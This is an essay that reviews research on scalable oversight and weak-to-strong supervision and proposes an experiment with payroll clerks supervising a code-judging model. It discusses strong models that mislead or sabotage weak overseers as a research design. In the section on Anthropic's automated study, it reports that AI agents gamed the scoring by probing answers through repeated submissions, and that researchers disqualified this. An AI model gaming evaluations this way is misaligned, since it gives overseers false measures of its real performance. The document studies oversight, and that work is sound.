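Suppose a model that can read only a few pages at a time has to find out whether a tenant may sublet under a 300-page lease. It can ask a second model, which can read the whole lease, for an answer and the exact wording, and it can look up the page. The first model's prompt includes a warning that the second is not always consistent or trustworthy. The model judges in the debates by Khan and colleagues were in a similar position, because they could not read the story under discussion.

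Once the short-context model has the right clause in front of it, it may understand the clause as well as the long-context model does. Someone checking a mathematical proof, by contrast, might read the faulty step and still miss the mistake. This design is therefore a good imitation of an overseer who has too much to read, but a poor one of an overseer who can't follow what they read.

A more basic difficulty is that if the two models differ only in ability, the weak one should just ask the strong one for the answer and copy it. If the strong model is right 80% of the time and the weak one can't tell which answers are wrong, copying gives 80% accuracy, and trying to correct the strong model would do more harm than good. An experiment like this rewards blind trust, which oversight is supposed to avoid.

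Researchers have to give the strong model some reason or tendency to mislead. Debate does this by making one side argue for a wrong answer. In chess, an adviser could suggest a random move every so often, or learn to suggest moves that look sensible to a weak player but lose the game. The result will depend heavily on how the model misleads. A weak player may notice random blunders but miss careful sabotage, and nobody knows which is more like the failures of future AI.

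Another option is to give the weak model a goal that is hidden from the strong model. For example, a hidden prompt could give the weak model the goal of finding a flat where it can keep a piano, and the strong model would have to find this out and choose a suitable flat. The weak model then can't simply defer to the strong model, because only the weak model has been given the goal. This gives it some of the authority that people have over their own goals. But a goal in a prompt is fixed and clearly stated, whereas people often work out what they want as they go along.

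### Supervisors who know different things

People's knowledge is usually uneven. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI's accuracy from judgements like this. For each multiple-choice question, they choose one option at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct. Usually the specialist can only rule it out. The AI's accuracy can then be estimated as

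accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where K is the number of options and q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoids the option the specialist ruled out. Suppose there are four options and the AI is wrong 30% of the time. A third of its wrong answers will happen to be the option ruled out, so it avoids that option on 90% of questions. The formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, which is the AI's true accuracy.

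However, each judgement contains less information than an ordinary label, so matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy times as many judgements. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right only 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents. The agents it found outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

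However, the researchers simulated the specialists by generating their judgements from answer keys, so the judgements contained no mistakes. Real specialists would make some, and the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. With 16 options, an error of two percentage points in q would change the estimated accuracy by 30 points.

Specialised supervisors can also train a student. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) divided the categories in an image recognition task among up to eight weak models, each trained on its own share. For each image, their method chose the specialist whose answer was closest to the student's current answer, and discarded labels that differed too much from the student's predictions. With eight specialists, the PGR was more than 15% higher than with one generalist.

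This method would probably waste much of an uneven human supervisor's expertise. If the student confidently labels a picture a wolf and a dog specialist correctly labels it a husky, the method may choose another supervisor or discard the specialist's label. The specialists are also uneven only compared with each other. The design doesn't require any of them to be better than the student at anything, whereas a person with a real area of strength would be better than the student in that area.

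Human supervisors also have to judge unfamiliar cases, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trained weak models on one kind of data and had them label another. A stronger model trained on those labels in the ordinary way did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distorted image. This matters because the usual experiment gives the supervisor correct answers to very similar questions, which people overseeing superhuman AI won't have.

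RAVEN uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student, starting with the items on which they all agree. In one test, weak models that had learned to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness instead. RAVEN raised the PGR from 0.22 with a single supervisor to 0.59 with three. The student usually came to give the most weight to the most accurate weak model, even though it had no correct answers to check them against.

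It is less clear how well RAVEN would work with human supervisors. In the main experiments, the weak models differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture the diversity of human annotators. In further tests with weak models trained on different data, RAVEN still did best, but its average PGR was only about 0.10. Starting with labels that all the supervisors agree on would be a bad idea if they shared a misconception. Because RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for all items, it can't give more weight to a nurse on questions about night shifts and to an accountant on questions about tax.

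Li and Cai's results count against simply relying on the most accurate supervisor. They also proved, for their simplified students, that a supervisor who looks redundant in a group can still improve the student, while one who looks useful may add nothing. The benefit depends on whether the new supervisor's errors offset those the student would otherwise inherit.

There is some evidence that groups of real people can add information a stronger model lacks. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), 415 crowd workers labelled 3,177 passages from scientific papers, with 20 labels for each passage. The best method of combining their labels was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's raised accuracy to as much as 87.5%, although only two of the eight combining methods did significantly better than GPT-4 alone. These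 figures measure the accuracy of the labels, so they don't show how much of the improvement a student model trained on them would learn.

### Anthropic's automated study

Researchers can also keep the same supervisor and look for better ways to train the student. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported trying to automate this search. Their weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and their student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

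Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments, share findings on a forum and submit predictions for scoring. Each agent started with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

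Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested two of the resulting methods on other tasks with the same pair of models. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied on what the student could do before training, and the student was much weaker at code.

Applying one of the agents' methods to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved the result by only half a point, which could easily be chance. The method had a PGR of 0.78 according to the researchers' own account, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective one. The failure therefore doesn't show that the method with a PGR of 0.97 would also have failed. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's own preferences poorly, and the method depends on those preferences.

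The 0.97 may also be somewhat too high. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time, so they could keep whatever worked on the test questions. Some changed one prediction at a time to work out the correct answers from the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, and the 0.94 on mathematics suggests that much of the improvement was real.

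One disqualified entry ran the code against tests, which made both the weak labels and the student's own knowledge unnecessary. A human overseer could run the same tests, and should do so. The ban makes sense if code stands in for work that can't be tested, but it also means the PGR doesn't measure one of the most useful things a human overseer can do.

### What a high PGR means for human supervisors

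A tiny model can supervise a larger one with a PGR of 0.97, but this may not mean that people would do at least as well, because some of these methods rely very little on the supervisor.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activations for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. The search needs no labels, only the requirement that the judgement reverse when the two replies swap places. It doesn't establish which end of the pattern means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak model's labels. It then trains the student mainly on items where the pattern and the weak label agree.

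A person and a small model might be almost interchangeable here, because either could say which end of the pattern is which. However, the method gives little weight to items on which the supervisor and the pattern disagree, including any where a person has noticed something the student missed. A high PGR achieved this way shows that the student already had the ability and that the method found it, but it is very little evidence about how much a better supervisor could have contributed.

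Wen, Ankner and colleagues went further and removed the supervisor. Their method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. Training on these labels gave 77.0% accuracy on checking mathematics, compared with 78.1% for correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On the chatbot replies, students trained this way scored 68.0%, better than those trained on crowd workers' labels.

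The result on misconceptions is reassuring because a method that looks for consistency could have picked out what people believe instead of what is true. But the test had no human labels that could push the model towards those misconceptions, and it used familiar questions with known answers.

The same researchers also showed a case where a supervisor is necessary. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. Without labels, it did no better than chance. The model had the concepts of poetry and the sun, but no information about this person's preference. Even fairly inaccurate labels would have helped by supplying some of that information.

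A high PGR is encouraging for human supervision on tasks where the AI can already recognize a good answer. It is much less informative where people have to tell the AI what they want or correct its confident mistakes. Researchers could make PGR more useful by always training one student without a supervisor as well and reporting how much the supervisor adds.

### A two-by-two experiment

None of these studies separates the effect of uneven knowledge from the effect of being able to ask questions and run tests. An experiment with four groups of supervisors could do so. Suppose the supervisors judge whether short payroll programs are correct, and exhaustive testing provides the answer key. The numbers below are illustrative.

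| | Passive: one verdict | Active: questions, three test runs and a final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly weaker | Small model | Same small model |
| Uneven | Payroll clerks | Other clerks with the same skills |

The clerks know little about programming but a lot about night shifts and overtime. On their own, they judge 60% of programs correctly. Because the researchers can adjust the small model but not the clerks, they choose one that also gets 60% right on the same programs. The large model judges 80% correctly without supervision and 90% after training on correct answers.

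As with Supervisors A and B, the small model is right only where the large model is right, while the clerks correctly judge half of the programs the large model gets wrong. The researchers train identical copies of the large model on each group's labels, using the same method and number of labels, and test them on new programs. A student that ignores its supervisor would score 80%, for a PGR of (80 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.67, so it is better to compare the students' scores with 80% than to look only at the PGR.

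The arguments about human supervision predict different results:

| Argument | Small model, passive | Small model, active | Clerks, passive | Clerks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human strengths reach the student | 80% | 81% | 83% | 87% |
| The student copies human errors, and the AI persuades its overseers | 80% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Only tools and questions matter | 80% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| The student learns nothing from any supervisor | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

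If human strengths carry over to the student, clerks should supervise better than the small model even when they are passive. Tests should also help clerks more than the small model, because clerks know which shifts to try. If only tools and questions matter, the small model should benefit from them as much as clerks do.

On the pessimistic argument, passive clerks will make the student worse by teaching it their shared misconceptions. Letting them question the AI then raises the score from 76% to 78%, but only because they accept more of its answers, right and wrong. Because this could look like successful oversight, the researchers should separately score the kinds of program that the large model judged wrongly before training. Those scores should improve if the clerks correct the AI, but not if they give in to it.

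Active supervisors will probably produce more accurate labels, so the groups may differ in accuracy by the end even if they started out equal. To account for this, the researchers should train more students on subsets of the final labels that contain the same share of errors. If the differences between the groups disappear, active supervision helped only by reducing the number of errors. If they remain, the kind of error matters too.

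The large model should also defend a planted fault in some of the programs. Otherwise, a supervisor could do well by always agreeing with the large model, which is also a weakness of artificial sandwiching.

The experiment would be expensive but feasible. Judges in the debates by Rahman and colleagues took 11 minutes per program, and at that rate 2,000 active verdicts would take about 370 hours. Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model on roughly 2,000 comparisons of chatbot replies.

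Replacing the small model with clerks changes the pattern of strengths, but it may also make the supervisor's mistakes easier for the student to copy because they are human. A small model trained specifically on payroll rules would help separate the two explanations, since its knowledge would be uneven but not human. If its students did as well as the clerks' students, uneven knowledge would be enough to explain the human advantage. If the clerks' students repeated many more of their supervisors' mistakes, the more likely explanation would be that human errors are easier to copy.
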